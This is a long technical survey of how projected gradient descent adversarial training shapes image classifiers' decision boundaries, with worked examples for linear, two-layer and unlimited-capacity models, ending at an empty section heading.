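# Where projected gradient descent adversarial training puts the decision boundary

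## The min-max objective and what it promises about each training point

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning classifier resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Even a very accurate image classifier can lack this resistance. Someone with access to the network can often make it mislabel an image it had classified correctly by changing the pixels by amounts too small to notice. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In the best-known form of adversarial training, an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for an adversarial example near each training image, and the training procedure then adjusts the network on the altered images instead of the originals. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) formulates this procedure as a single optimisation problem,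 a maximum nested inside a minimum. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one or more for each label, and the surfaces where regions meet form its decision boundary. Protecting an image against every small change means keeping the boundary out of a small box around that image. A perfect solution of the optimisation problem, with a loss near zero, would keep the boundary outside the box around every training image. Actual training only approximates this solution, and the boundary's position depends on the data, the network and the quality of the search.

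### Classifiers, boundaries and margins

A classifier here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns a score, called a logit, for each of K classes. It predicts the class with the highest logit. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so K is 10. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d is 3,072. Software usually scales the colour values to run from 0 to 1.

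Logits become probabilities when each is exponentiated and divided by the sum of the exponentials. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and ln 2 (about 0.693) when it is one half, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two classes tie. The margin of a correctly classified point is its distance in input space to the nearest part of that boundary. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. It is positive where the model is right, zero on the boundary, and negative where the model is wrong. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) warn in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* that a larger logit margin need not mean a larger margin. For example,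 multiplying every logit by 100 makes every logit margin 100 times larger but does not move the boundary.

Distance here means L-infinity distance, the largest change in any single coordinate. The epsilon-ball around a point contains every input that differs from it by at most epsilon (ε) in each coordinate. It is a square in two dimensions and a cube in three. For a CIFAR-10 image, it is a cube in 3,072 dimensions with 2<sup>3072</sup> corners, too many for any search to check. The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps of a colour value.

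A model is robust at a point if it gives the point's own label to every input in the point's epsilon-ball. For a correctly classified point, this happens exactly when the margin exceeds epsilon. The only assumption is that logits vary continuously with the input, as they do in standard networks. Suppose the margin exceeds epsilon, so the ball contains no boundary points. If the model gave some input in the ball another label, the logit margin would go from positive to negative along the straight line from the centre to that input. It would then be zero at some point on the line, which would be a boundary point inside the ball, a contradiction. Conversely, if the margin is epsilon or less, the ball contains the nearest boundary point, where the true class at best ties, and a tie counts as a failure.

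Robustness therefore has two equivalent descriptions, and *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) formulates both as optimisation problems. The first is to find the highest loss within a fixed ball, and the second is to find the shortest distance to an input that the model gets wrong. The second gives more information because its solution is the margin itself, but standard adversarial training uses the first.

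### The objective and the search inside the ball

For n training points $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier, $\ell$ the loss and $\delta_i$ the perturbation of the i-th point. The inner maximisation searches the epsilon-ball for the perturbation with the highest loss, and the loss at the true maximum is that point's worst-case loss. The outer minimisation adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average of these values. Mądry and colleagues state the problem as an average over the whole data distribution. A training run has only a finite sample, so it uses the sum above, which is the form given in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020).

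PGD attacks the inner problem in three lines:

$$\delta^{(0)} \sim \text{uniform on } [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^d$$

$$\tilde\delta = \delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),y\big)$$

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \max\big(\min(\tilde\delta,\epsilon),-\epsilon\big)$$

The search starts at a random place in the ball. It then moves every coordinate by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss, and clips any coordinate that has left the ball back to the nearest face. For images a further clip keeps the colour values between 0 and 1. The second and third lines repeat for a set number of steps. (The name says descent because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

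The sign in the second line comes from the shape of the ball, which is a cube and so lets every coordinate move equally far, however small its gradient. Over a short distance the loss is close to linear, so the best move sends each coordinate the full distance in the direction that increases the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, shows that for a linear loss with gradient g, the largest possible increase in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g's coordinates. Taking this step once, with length ε, from the original image is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the predecessor of PGD.

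The Torchattacks library runs projected gradient descent with a default radius of 8/255, a step of 2/255, ten steps and a random start. If a colour value's perturbation is 7/255 and its loss gradient is positive, the next step raises the perturbation to 9/255 and clipping returns it to 8/255. Ten steps total 20/255, so any coordinate can cross the full 16/255 width of the cube of allowed perturbations.

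PGD finds the loss at an actual input in the ball, so this loss can equal the worst-case loss or fall below it, but never exceed it. Liang and colleagues note that practitioners generally stop the search early instead of waiting for the optimum. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. As Zhao explains, the model may be robust or the search may have missed a better perturbation, and only a proof covering the whole ball can determine which.

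### How lowering the loss moves the boundary

After the search, the outer step treats the perturbed input as an ordinary training example and changes θ to lower the loss there. Mądry and colleagues motivate this with Danskin's theorem, a classical result on the gradient of a maximum. Suppose x is classified correctly, but PGD has found a misclassified input x′ in the ball around it. The boundary then runs between the two. Lowering the loss at x′ raises the true class's probability there. Once the logit margin at x′ turns positive, x′ is classified correctly, and the piece of boundary that separated it from x has moved out past it, or at least around it.

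Xu and colleagues give the speed of this movement. Let $\hat x$ be the boundary point nearest to x, R the margin of x, and φ the logit margin as a function of the input. Then, in L-infinity distance,

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = \frac{\text{rate at which training raises } \varphi \text{ at } \hat x}{\|\nabla_x \varphi(\hat x)\|_1},$$

where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The formula follows from keeping φ at zero on a moving surface. If an update lifts the logit margin at $\hat x$ by 0.01, the surface has to retreat until φ has dropped by 0.01 again, and with a gradient sum of 5 that takes a distance of 0.002, about half a brightness step. Where the logits are flatter the same lift moves the boundary further.

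The formula concerns the nearest boundary point, but PGD looks for the point of highest loss, and the two are generally different. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) works out what follows when the loss is the negative of the logit margin. If epsilon equals the margin, the worst point in the ball is the nearest boundary point, and lowering the worst-case loss cannot shrink the margin. If the margin is larger than epsilon, the update increases a lower bound on it. If the margin is smaller than epsilon, which is the case that training is supposed to repair, the update increases only an upper bound. The update is certain to push outward a contour of some positive loss beyond the boundary, but the boundary itself can move either way. The paper illustrates this in one dimension with two updated loss curves that have dropped by the same amount at distance epsilon, one with a larger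 margin than before and the other with a smaller one. A single update therefore doesn't guarantee that the boundary moves away from every training point, and the guarantee has to come from the level that the loss finally reaches.

### From a small loss to a correct ball

Mądry and colleagues state that a model whose parameters give a nearly vanishing worst-case risk is perfectly robust to the perturbations in question. For cross-entropy at a single point, a worst-case loss below ln 2 (about 0.693) is small enough to guarantee this. The true class then has a probability above one half at every input in the ball, so no other class can overtake it. The whole ball therefore gets the right label, and the decision boundary lies outside it.

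A loss below ln 2 guarantees a correct prediction, but a loss above it proves an error only when there are two classes. With more classes, the true class can win with much less than half the probability. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) build an example on this gap in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Take ten classes and two inputs in the same ball. At input A, the true class has probability 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the rest have 0.10 each, so the model is right, with a loss of 2.21. At input B, the true class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51, so the model is wrong, with a loss of 0.71. A search for the highest cross-entropy picks A and misses B, the actual adversarial example. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attack should maximise the rival's lead in logits and that cross-entropy should be left to the outer step. With K classes, the winning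 class has probability at least 1/K, so any loss above ln K proves an error. For ten classes, ln K is 2.30, so only a loss between 0.69 and 2.30 leaves it unclear whether the model is right.

Training reports usually give an average over points, and an average is a much blunter instrument. Every point at which the model is not robust has a worst-case loss of at least ln 2. Markov's inequality, which limits how many members of a group can be large when their mean is small, then gives

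$$\text{share of training points that fail} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average worst-case loss}}{\ln 2}.$$

Even an average loss of 0.05 allows up to 7.2% of the points to fail, or about 3,600 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Reaching that limit requires every failure to have a loss of exactly ln 2 and every other image to have a loss of zero. If each failure had a loss of 3, the same average would allow at most 1.7% of the points to fail. The average alone rules out all failures only if it is below ln 2 divided by 50,000, which is about 0.000014. All of these figures assume the true worst-case loss. The PGD loss can be lower, so a bound computed from it proves nothing about inputs that PGD did not find.

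### Many boundaries attain the same optimum

Even a perfect solution does not determine where the boundary lies. Cross-entropy is a stand-in for the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The worst-case 0-1 loss at a point is 0 if the model is robust there and 1 if it is not. Every boundary outside all the balls therefore has a worst-case loss of 0, whether it passes just beyond a ball or far from it.

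Cross-entropy adds little constraint on where the boundary falls, as an example with two training points on a line shows. Class A is at 0, class B is at 1, epsilon is 0.1, and the classifier is a logistic curve (a smooth step from A to B) that crosses one half at a threshold t. Any t between 0.1 and 0.9 clears both balls. For a curve of steepness 20, the average worst-case loss is 0.0003 at t = 0.5 and 0.063 at t = 0.2, so the middle threshold has the lower loss. At steepness 200, however, the loss at t = 0.2 falls to about a billionth. Either threshold can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, and which one a training run ends at depends on the path it takes. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, use the standard term implicit bias for the selection an optimisation algorithm makes among the solutions compatible with its objective. The architecture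 also limits the possible boundaries to shapes the network can represent.

The freedom in placing the boundary persists when balls of different classes touch and some error is unavoidable. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) studies the classifiers with the lowest possible worst-case 0-1 loss on a whole distribution, and gives an example on a line. The minority class is a tenth of the data and is spread evenly from −1/4 to 1/4, the majority class fills the rest of the interval from −1 to 1, and epsilon is 1/8. Labelling the entire line "majority" is optimal and misclassifies the whole minority, an error of 10%. Relabelling any part of the stretch from −1/8 to 1/8 as "minority", in any number of scattered pieces, leaves the error at 10%, because essentially every minority point there is still within 1/8 of a place with the wrong label and no majority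 point is near enough to be affected. An optimal classifier can therefore have no boundary at all or an arbitrarily fragmented one. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that such families have a smallest and a largest member, with all other optimal regions in between.

The choice of substitute loss also matters more than in ordinary training. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) proves that no convex loss is consistent in the adversarial setting, meaning that minimizing the substitute does not necessarily minimize the worst-case 0-1 loss. Frank reports a later, more precise result that, for data with a probability density, a convex loss is consistent exactly when the optimal classifier is unique, apart from the harmless relabelling just described.

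### Three senses of "converged"

Writers who say that adversarial training has converged may be making any of three separate claims: that the parameters have stopped changing, that the PGD loss has stopped falling, or that the run has reached the true value of the min-max problem.

The parameters may never converge during adversarial training. Feng and Paudice analyse linear classifiers on data where a flat boundary through the origin can separate the balls around the training points. In this setting the weights grow forever, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction still converges, and so does the boundary, but very slowly. In one two-point example, the error in direction approaches ln ln t / ln t after t steps, which is still 0.19 at a million steps. The worst-case loss tends to zero, though on some datasets it increases infinitely often along the way.

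A low PGD loss shows only that the perturbed points PGD finds have low loss. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for sufficiently wide networks, training brings the loss under the chosen attack to within a small tolerance of the best worst-case loss available near the starting parameters. The theorem holds for any attack, including one that leaves the input unchanged. With that attack it describes ordinary training, which offers no protection, so what the theorem implies about robustness depends entirely on how close the attack comes to the true maximum loss.

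Even at the true min-max value, the decision boundary can cross the balls around training points, because that value may be large. If a network is too simple to bend its boundary around the balls, the boundary can cut through many of them even at the lowest loss the network can achieve.

### The conditions of the promise

The conclusion that the boundary lies outside every ball requires the inner maximum to be exact, since otherwise training minimizes a loss lower than the true worst-case loss. The final loss must also be near zero at every training point, not just on average. Even then, the conclusion covers only the training points, because the objective contains no term for any other image, and the boundary can pass through the ball around a new photograph.

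The last condition, on the data and the radius, is that the label of a ball's centre must be correct for every input in the ball. Gao and colleagues assume a minimal version of this, that overlapping balls have centres with the same label. If this fails, no network can bring the loss close to zero. An input shared by two balls with different labels would need a high probability for both classes, but the two probabilities sum to at most 1, so the worst-case losses of the two points average at least ln 2. Such an input exists whenever two differently labelled training points lie within 2ε of each other.

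## Linear and two-layer classifiers: boundaries that can be worked out exactly

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has a formula, so adversarial training minimises the true worst-case loss, and the data, the radius and the optimisation algorithm determine where the final boundary lies. Two-layer networks, which pass the input through one layer of simple nonlinear units before computing the score, have no such formula, and the proofs about them are much more limited.

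### The inner maximum in closed form

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, computes the score w·x + b, where w holds one weight per coordinate, w·x is the sum of the products w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>, and b is a constant. The classifier predicts the sign of the score, so its boundary is flat. A point is on the correct side when y(w·x + b) is positive. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, equals ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b))). It falls as y(w·x + b) rises, so the worst perturbation is the one that makes y(w·x + b) smallest.

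A perturbation δ changes the product by the sum of the terms yw<sub>j</sub>δ<sub>j</sub>. Each coordinate can move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the lowest value of each term is −ε|w<sub>j</sub>|, at δ<sub>j</sub> = −yε sign(w<sub>j</sub>). Adding the terms gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big) \;=\; y(w\cdot x+b)-\epsilon\|w\|_1,$$

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The worst-case loss is the logistic loss of this reduced score. The ball is clear of the boundary when the reduced score is positive, so the margin of a correctly classified point is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₁. For balls measured in ordinary straight-line (L2) distance, the same argument subtracts ε times the length of w.

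PGD solves this inner problem exactly. The sign of the loss gradient is the same everywhere in the ball, so every step moves toward the same corner, and ten steps of the usual size reach it.

### Two points at several radii

Take the points a = (1, 0.6) with label +1 and −a with label −1, and set b = 0 so that the boundary passes through the origin. By symmetry, both points have the same worst-case score, w₁ + 0.6w₂ − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|).

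In clean training, every gradient step adds a positive multiple of a to the weights, so w, starting from zero, stays proportional to (1, 0.6). The margin is (1 + 0.36)/1.6 = 0.85, which is less than 0.9, so the boundary cuts the ball of radius 0.9 around a. At the ball's lower left corner, (0.1, −0.3), the score is 0.1 − 0.18 = −0.08.

While both weights are positive, the worst point in the ball around a is the lower left corner, (1 − ε, 0.6 − ε), and each step of adversarial training adds a positive multiple of that corner to w. At ε = 0.3 the corner is (0.7, 0.3), so the direction of w tends to that of (0.7, 0.3). At ε = 0.9 the corner is (0.1, −0.3), so each step raises w₁ and lowers w₂ until w₂ turns negative. The worst point is then the upper left corner, (0.1, 1.5), and the next step raises w₂ again. From then on w₂ stays near zero while w₁ keeps growing, so the boundary tends to the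 vertical axis.

| Training radius ε | Limiting direction of w | Margin of both points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | (1, 0.6) | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1.1 | none (w = 0) | none |

No boundary through the origin can have a margin above 1, because the origin is at L-infinity distance 1 from a. Adversarial training reaches that maximum for every radius ε from 0.6 up to, but not including, 1. At smaller radii the margin is below 1, but the boundary still does not cross the balls used in training. At ε = 0.3 even the clean boundary does not cross them, yet adversarial training still rotates it.

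At ε = 0.9, any weight direction with w₂/w₁ between −1/15 and 1/3 gives a boundary that misses both balls, and the loss goes to zero as the weights grow, so many boundaries share the same optimum. Gradient descent converges to the boundary perpendicular to the shortest line segment from the origin to the ball.

At ε = 1.1 the two balls overlap, so the worst-case score is at most −0.1|w₁| − 0.5|w₂|, which is negative for every w except zero. The best classifier has w = 0 and a loss of ln 2, so every input in the plane is a tie between the two classes. Mądry and colleagues saw something similar in small image networks, which collapsed to predicting a single class.

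*Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves the general rule behind the last row. When ε is smaller than the largest margin a linear classifier can attain on the data, the worst-case loss can approach zero, but only as the weights grow without limit. When ε is larger than that margin, the objective has a single finite minimiser, which clean training would share if it had a suitable penalty on the L1 norm of the weights. With more data, this minimiser can be nonzero. For example, if points at 1 and 3 on a line have one label, points at −1 and −3 have the other, and ε = 1.5, the best w is positive. The boundary at zero lies outside the balls around 3 and −3 but cuts through those around 1 and −1.

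### Which direction, and how fast

Li and colleagues prove that the pattern in the table holds for any number of points. They assume that a flat boundary through the origin separates the classes, that the radius is below the largest attainable margin, that the loss is exponential (they say the argument extends to the logistic loss), and that gradient descent starts at zero with small steps. The weights then converge in direction to the classifier with the largest L2 margin on an enlarged dataset, in which a ball replaces each training point. The boundary therefore depends on both the distance used by the attack, which determines the shape of the ball, and the L2 distance, which gradient descent uses to maximise the margin.

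Training against L-infinity attacks does not always find the largest L-infinity margin. Li and colleagues give an example much like the one above, with points (10, 1) and (−10, −1) and a radius of 0.5. The weights converge to the direction (19, 1), which has an L-infinity margin of 9.55. This direction lies between the clean direction (10, 1), with a margin of 9.18, and the best L-infinity direction (1, 0), with a margin of 10.

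Li and colleagues' proof for the exact cube has a small gap. They prove the limit for smoothed versions of the cube and then take the smoothing to zero, a step they call natural but do not justify in detail. They also trained on a four-point dataset for 500,000 steps, once with the cube and once with a very close smooth approximation, and the two runs behaved similarly. The two-point example does not need this step because its updates can be followed by hand.

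The proved bound on the error in direction shrinks only like 1/log t after t steps. Convergence could be faster than the bound, but in the two-point example it is that slow. At ε = 0.3, with steps of size 1, the first update moves w along (1, 0.6), because at w = 0 no perturbation changes the loss. All later updates add multiples of (0.7, 0.3), so the first update's effect on the direction shrinks only as w grows. The ratio w₂/w₁ should converge to 0.4286. It is about 0.440 after a thousand steps and 0.434 after a million, so training a thousand times as long halves the error.

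Clearing the balls takes far fewer steps than reaching the limiting direction. In the same run, the worst-case loss falls below 0.05 after about 35 steps. At ε = 0.9, reaching that loss takes roughly 2,000 steps, because the ball comes within 0.1 of the boundary and each update raises the worst-case score very little.

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) bounds the number of training steps needed to put every L2 ball of radius ε around a training point entirely on the correct side of the boundary. The result uses the logistic loss and assumes linearly separable data, inputs of length at most 1, and ε below the largest attainable L2 margin γ. Under these conditions, the average worst-case loss after t steps falls at a rate of about (ln t)²/t. Once this loss is below ln 2 divided by the number of training points, every ball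 is on the correct side. The number of steps needed grows as a power of 1/(γ − ε).

They first show where the power comes from with a variant of the perceptron, an old learning rule that changes w only when it finds a mistake. Here a mistake is any ball that is not clear, and the update adds the worst point of that ball, multiplied by its label. Each update raises the component of w along the best direction by at least γ − ε. It raises the squared length of w by at most (1 + ε)². After T updates the component is at least T(γ − ε) and the length at most √T(1 + ε). A component can't be longer than the whole vector, so

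$$T \le \left(\frac{1+\epsilon}{\gamma-\epsilon}\right)^2.$$

With γ = 1 and ε = 0.9, the rule stops after at most 361 updates, with every ball clear.

Clean training can take exponentially longer to reach the same margin. Charles and colleagues use a single point (1, 0) with label +1 and starting weights (0, c). Clean gradients never touch the second weight, so the boundary turns only because the first weight grows, roughly as ln t. For c = 1, an L2 margin of 0.99 takes about 1,100 steps and a margin of 0.999 about five billion. (Their printed lower bound, exp(c/(1 − ε)) steps, is too high. For c = 1 and ε = 0.5 it rules out success through step 7, yet the margin passes 0.5 at step 2. The growth is still exponential, with an exponent of order 1/√(1 − ε).)

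Training on adversarial examples does not by itself give this speed-up. Charles and colleagues also consider a learner that, in every round, outputs some boundary that correctly classifies all the training points and all the adversarial examples found so far. With just two training points in d dimensions, the margin of such a learner can stay small for a number of rounds exponential in d, because a high-dimensional space has enough directions for the boundary to avoid the examples already found and still pass close to the training points. Gradient steps prevent this because they accumulate, so every adversarial example has a lasting effect on the weights.

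For L2 balls, Li and colleagues prove that adversarial training converges to the same direction as clean training, the one with the largest L2 margin, and can converge faster. The error in direction after T steps is about 1/√T, against 1/log T for clean training. This rate requires a radius just below the largest attainable margin, with a gap that shrinks as the planned number of steps grows, so a practitioner would have to know that margin before training. At any fixed radius, the proved rate is again logarithmic, with a better constant. In experiments by Charles and colleagues on synthetic two-dimensional data and the Iris flower dataset, the margin rose quickly to the training radius and then grew slowly.

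### When the highest loss is not a mistake

For networks with more than one layer, PGD has to search for the worst perturbation, so the choice of objective matters. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, point out that cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. Minimising this bound in the outer step forces the error down, but maximising it in the inner step need not raise the error, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero. They propose maximising a lower bound instead, obtained by reflecting the loss about the origin. If z is the score times the label, this turns the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−z)) into −ln(1 + exp(z)).

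With two classes, the inner problem has the same solution under the logistic loss and the reflected loss. Both losses fall as z rises, so they peak at the same input, which is misclassified if any input in the ball is. But at z = 10, where the classifier is confidently right, the logistic loss has a slope of about 0.00005 and the reflected loss a slope of almost 1. A search that moves in proportion to the gradient therefore hardly moves from such a point under the logistic loss, while one that uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate takes the same steps under both.

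Mianjy and Arora found this difference in small networks trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. For a network trained on clean data, an L2 attack of radius 2 that follows raw gradients raised the error to 0.3%, while the same attack with the reflected loss raised it to 25.6%. Reflection made no difference for the two sign-based attacks they tried. Even a network trained against the plain L2 attack had an error of 3.4% under the reflected attack, compared with 0.2% under the plain one.

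With three or more classes, the input that exactly maximizes cross-entropy can still be classified correctly, as in the ten-class example of Robey and colleagues. Mianjy and Arora give a case small enough to check by hand. The three logits are the coordinates of the input (3, 2, 1), and the true class is the first. The attack may change each coordinate by at most 0.51, with a total L2 length of at most about 0.708. Lowering the first logit and raising the second by just over half a unit each puts the second ahead. The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy also raises the third logit, since this too lowers the true class's probability, but that leaves less length for changing the first two. It ends at about (2.49, 2.475, 1.12), where the first class still wins. When Mianjy and Arora ranked every perturbation on a fine grid by each loss, far more of the top-ranked ones changed the label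 under the reflected loss than under cross-entropy.

Reflection has its own difficulty here because it requires a specific wrong class as its target. The obvious choice is the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit, but the nearest part of the boundary may belong to another class. Mianjy and Arora construct a linear classifier with logits 2, 1 and 0 at the starting point. No perturbation within a radius of 0.3 gives the runner-up the highest logit, but one can raise the lowest class's logit to 3.

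*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) concludes from the mismatch that training on perturbations which maximise an upper bound does not guarantee any improvement in robustness. This is correct when there are several classes, but the mismatch seems to matter little in practice, judging by the one direct comparison here. Mianjy and Arora trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 16 attack steps. Its robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack was 48.9% with cross-entropy in the inner loop and 48.8% with the reflected loss aimed at the runner-up class.

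### A guarantee for adversarially trained two-layer networks

The reflected loss lets Mianjy and Arora prove a theorem about adversarial training that includes the PGD search itself. Their theorem holds at any network width, whereas Gao and colleagues assumed very wide networks and took the attack as given. The network is a two-class classifier with m hidden units and no bias terms. It uses the leaky ReLU activation, which leaves positive values unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a leak λ between 0 and 1. The output weights stay fixed at +κ or −κ, and training adjusts only the hidden weights, using a fresh example at each step. The attacks are L2 perturbations of length at most ε.

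The central assumption is that a flat boundary through the origin separates the whole data distribution with an L2 margin γ larger than ε. A linear classifier would therefore be enough, and the theorem is only about whether training still finds a good network. The number of training steps needed grows as 1/(γ − ε)², as in the linear case. The result holds for new inputs from the distribution as well as the training points.

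However, the theorem guarantees a weaker kind of robustness. It bounds the share of inputs for which some attack makes the network wrong with a score at least β below zero, when the hidden weights are scaled to a total length of 1. The theorem requires β to be at least 2ε(1 − λ)κ√m. Attacks that cross the boundary by less than β don't count, so the boundary can enter the ball without violating the guarantee.

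With the hidden weights scaled in this way, the score changes by at most κ√m per unit of L2 distance, and so by at most εκ√m between the centre of a ball and any other point in it. If the network classifies the centre correctly, the score can reach −β somewhere in the ball only if 2(1 − λ) is at most 1, which requires a leak of at least one half. With a smaller leak, the only inputs that count as failures are ones the network already misclassifies without an attack. Practical leaks are often around 0.01, and for these the theorem bounds errors on clean inputs but doesn't limit how far the boundary cuts into the balls around correctly classified points. Reducing κ allows an arbitrarily small β, as Mianjy and Arora note, but it also shrinks every score in the same proportion, so the boundary doesn't move.

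When the leak is 1, the network is linear, β can be zero, and the theorem becomes a full guarantee for the ball. The paper attributes the difficulty in the nonlinear case to attacks that barely succeed. In a finite number of steps, PGD only gets near the worst point, and if that point is only just misclassified, a nearby point may be classified correctly.

### Clean training of two-layer networks

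Two further results concern only clean training and describe the boundary that adversarial training is supposed to correct. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, study two-layer networks with ordinary (non-leaky) ReLU units, trained by gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. The training points have length √d in d dimensions and are nearly at right angles to one another, each class makes up a fixed share of them, and there are few of them relative to d. Some network has a boundary at an L2 distance proportional to √d from every training point, the largest possible order of magnitude. But when clean training brings the loss to zero, it converges to a network in which a single, much shorter perturbation, added or subtracted according to the label, changes the prediction at every training point.

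The reason is that gradient descent tends toward networks that achieve a given logit margin with small weights. In a linear classifier, small weights at a fixed score put the boundary far from the training points, but in a two-layer network they can put it close. Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training points, one along each coordinate axis, half of them in each class. They compare two networks that each have one hidden unit per point and give every training point a score of exactly +1 or −1.

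In the robust network, each unit has a negative bias that keeps it switched off except near its own training point. The other network has no biases and weights half as large, so at any training point all the other units are at the threshold for switching on. A small change in many coordinates then switches on every unit of the opposite class at once. For d = 10,000, each training point has one coordinate equal to 100 and the rest zero. Although the two networks have identical logit margins, the L-infinity margin is 50 in the robust network and 0.02 in the other, which is 2,500 times smaller.

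The theorem applies only up to a certain number of training points, but the effect seems to extend further. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on as many as d<sup>1.5</sup> random points in d dimensions, with d up to 1,000. One short perturbation still changed the labels of all the points with the smallest scores, which were at least 92% of the data. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. The fragile network in the illustration would not minimize an adversarial objective with a moderate radius, since its worst-case loss is huge. The theorem does not show whether gradient descent on that objective would find the robust network.

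Clean training sometimes converges to the best boundary, but slowly. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) analyse a network with two ReLU units and two training points on a line, at −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0, with a margin of 1. They prove that gradient descent with a small fixed step approaches this margin from almost every initialization that classifies both points correctly with low enough loss, and that the gap shrinks at exactly the rate 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Earlier lower bounds of this kind covered only linear models.

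The mechanism is simple once each unit responds to only one of the points. The boundary is then at

$$x^\star = \frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2},$$

where w₁ and w₂ are the units' weights and b₁ and b₂ their biases. The numerator settles at a constant that depends on the starting values, and the denominator grows only as ln t. Training can even make the boundary worse at first. With biases of zero, a common starting choice, the boundary starts exactly at 0. If the two weights differ in size, the early updates push it away, and the slow return begins only afterwards.

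How much this matters depends on the margin required. For one range of starting weights, Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the boundary is still at least about 0.01 from the centre after a million steps of size 0.3, but an offset that small would barely affect a classifier. In about a tenth of successful runs from standard random starts, the numerator settles at 1 or more. With a numerator of 1 and steps of size 0.05, the boundary is about 0.08 off centre after a million steps. Getting within 0.01 would take more than 10<sup>40</sup> steps, but the boundary would be outside a ball of radius 0.9 long before then.

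## Unlimited capacity and data: the boundary the objective itself prefers

A linear or two-layer network can draw only certain boundaries, and gradient descent reaches only some of those. Several mathematicians have studied the objective without either restriction. They let any region of the input space have label 1, give the rest label 0, and minimise the worst-case 0-1 loss over the whole data distribution instead of a sample. The classes may overlap, meaning the same input can occur with either label. When they do, the minimum is above zero, every boundary crosses the balls around some points, and the objective determines which points.

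### Clean error plus a boundary penalty

Let A be the region with label 1 and A<sup>c</sup> the rest of the space. An attack succeeds on a class-0 point if A contains an input within ε of it, and on a class-1 point if A<sup>c</sup> does. The worst-case error is therefore

$$R_\epsilon(A) = P(\text{class 0, within } \epsilon \text{ of } A) + P(\text{class 1, within } \epsilon \text{ of } A^c).$$

A point inside A is at distance zero from A, so the first term includes class-0 points that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2023), in *The geometry of adversarial training in binary classification*, separate these ordinary errors from the rest:

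$$R_\epsilon(A) = R_0(A) + \epsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\epsilon(A).$$

Here R₀(A) is the clean error. The second term is the probability that the classifier labels a point correctly but the point lies less than ε from the boundary. These points form two strips along the boundary, with class-0 points just outside A and class-1 points just inside it.

Per stands for perimeter. In the plane, a thin strip along a curve has area close to its length times its width, so dividing the strips' probability by ε gives roughly the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data. The perimeter is nonlocal because it depends on data up to ε away from the boundary. The identity holds for any distance and for a finite sample, where the penalty counts the correctly classified training points with margins below ε.

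For L-infinity balls, the width of the strips depends on the boundary's direction. By the margin formula for linear classifiers, a flat boundary with unit normal n has strips of Euclidean width ε‖n‖₁. This width is ε for a boundary perpendicular to one axis, 1.41ε for a diagonal boundary in two dimensions, and up to 55ε in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. The L-infinity penalty therefore favours boundaries that depend on few coordinates.

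Bungert, García Trillos and Murray also prove that a best region exists under mild conditions. For Euclidean balls, at least one best region has a boundary without corners, even when the best boundary for clean data is ragged.

### Two overlapping classes on a line

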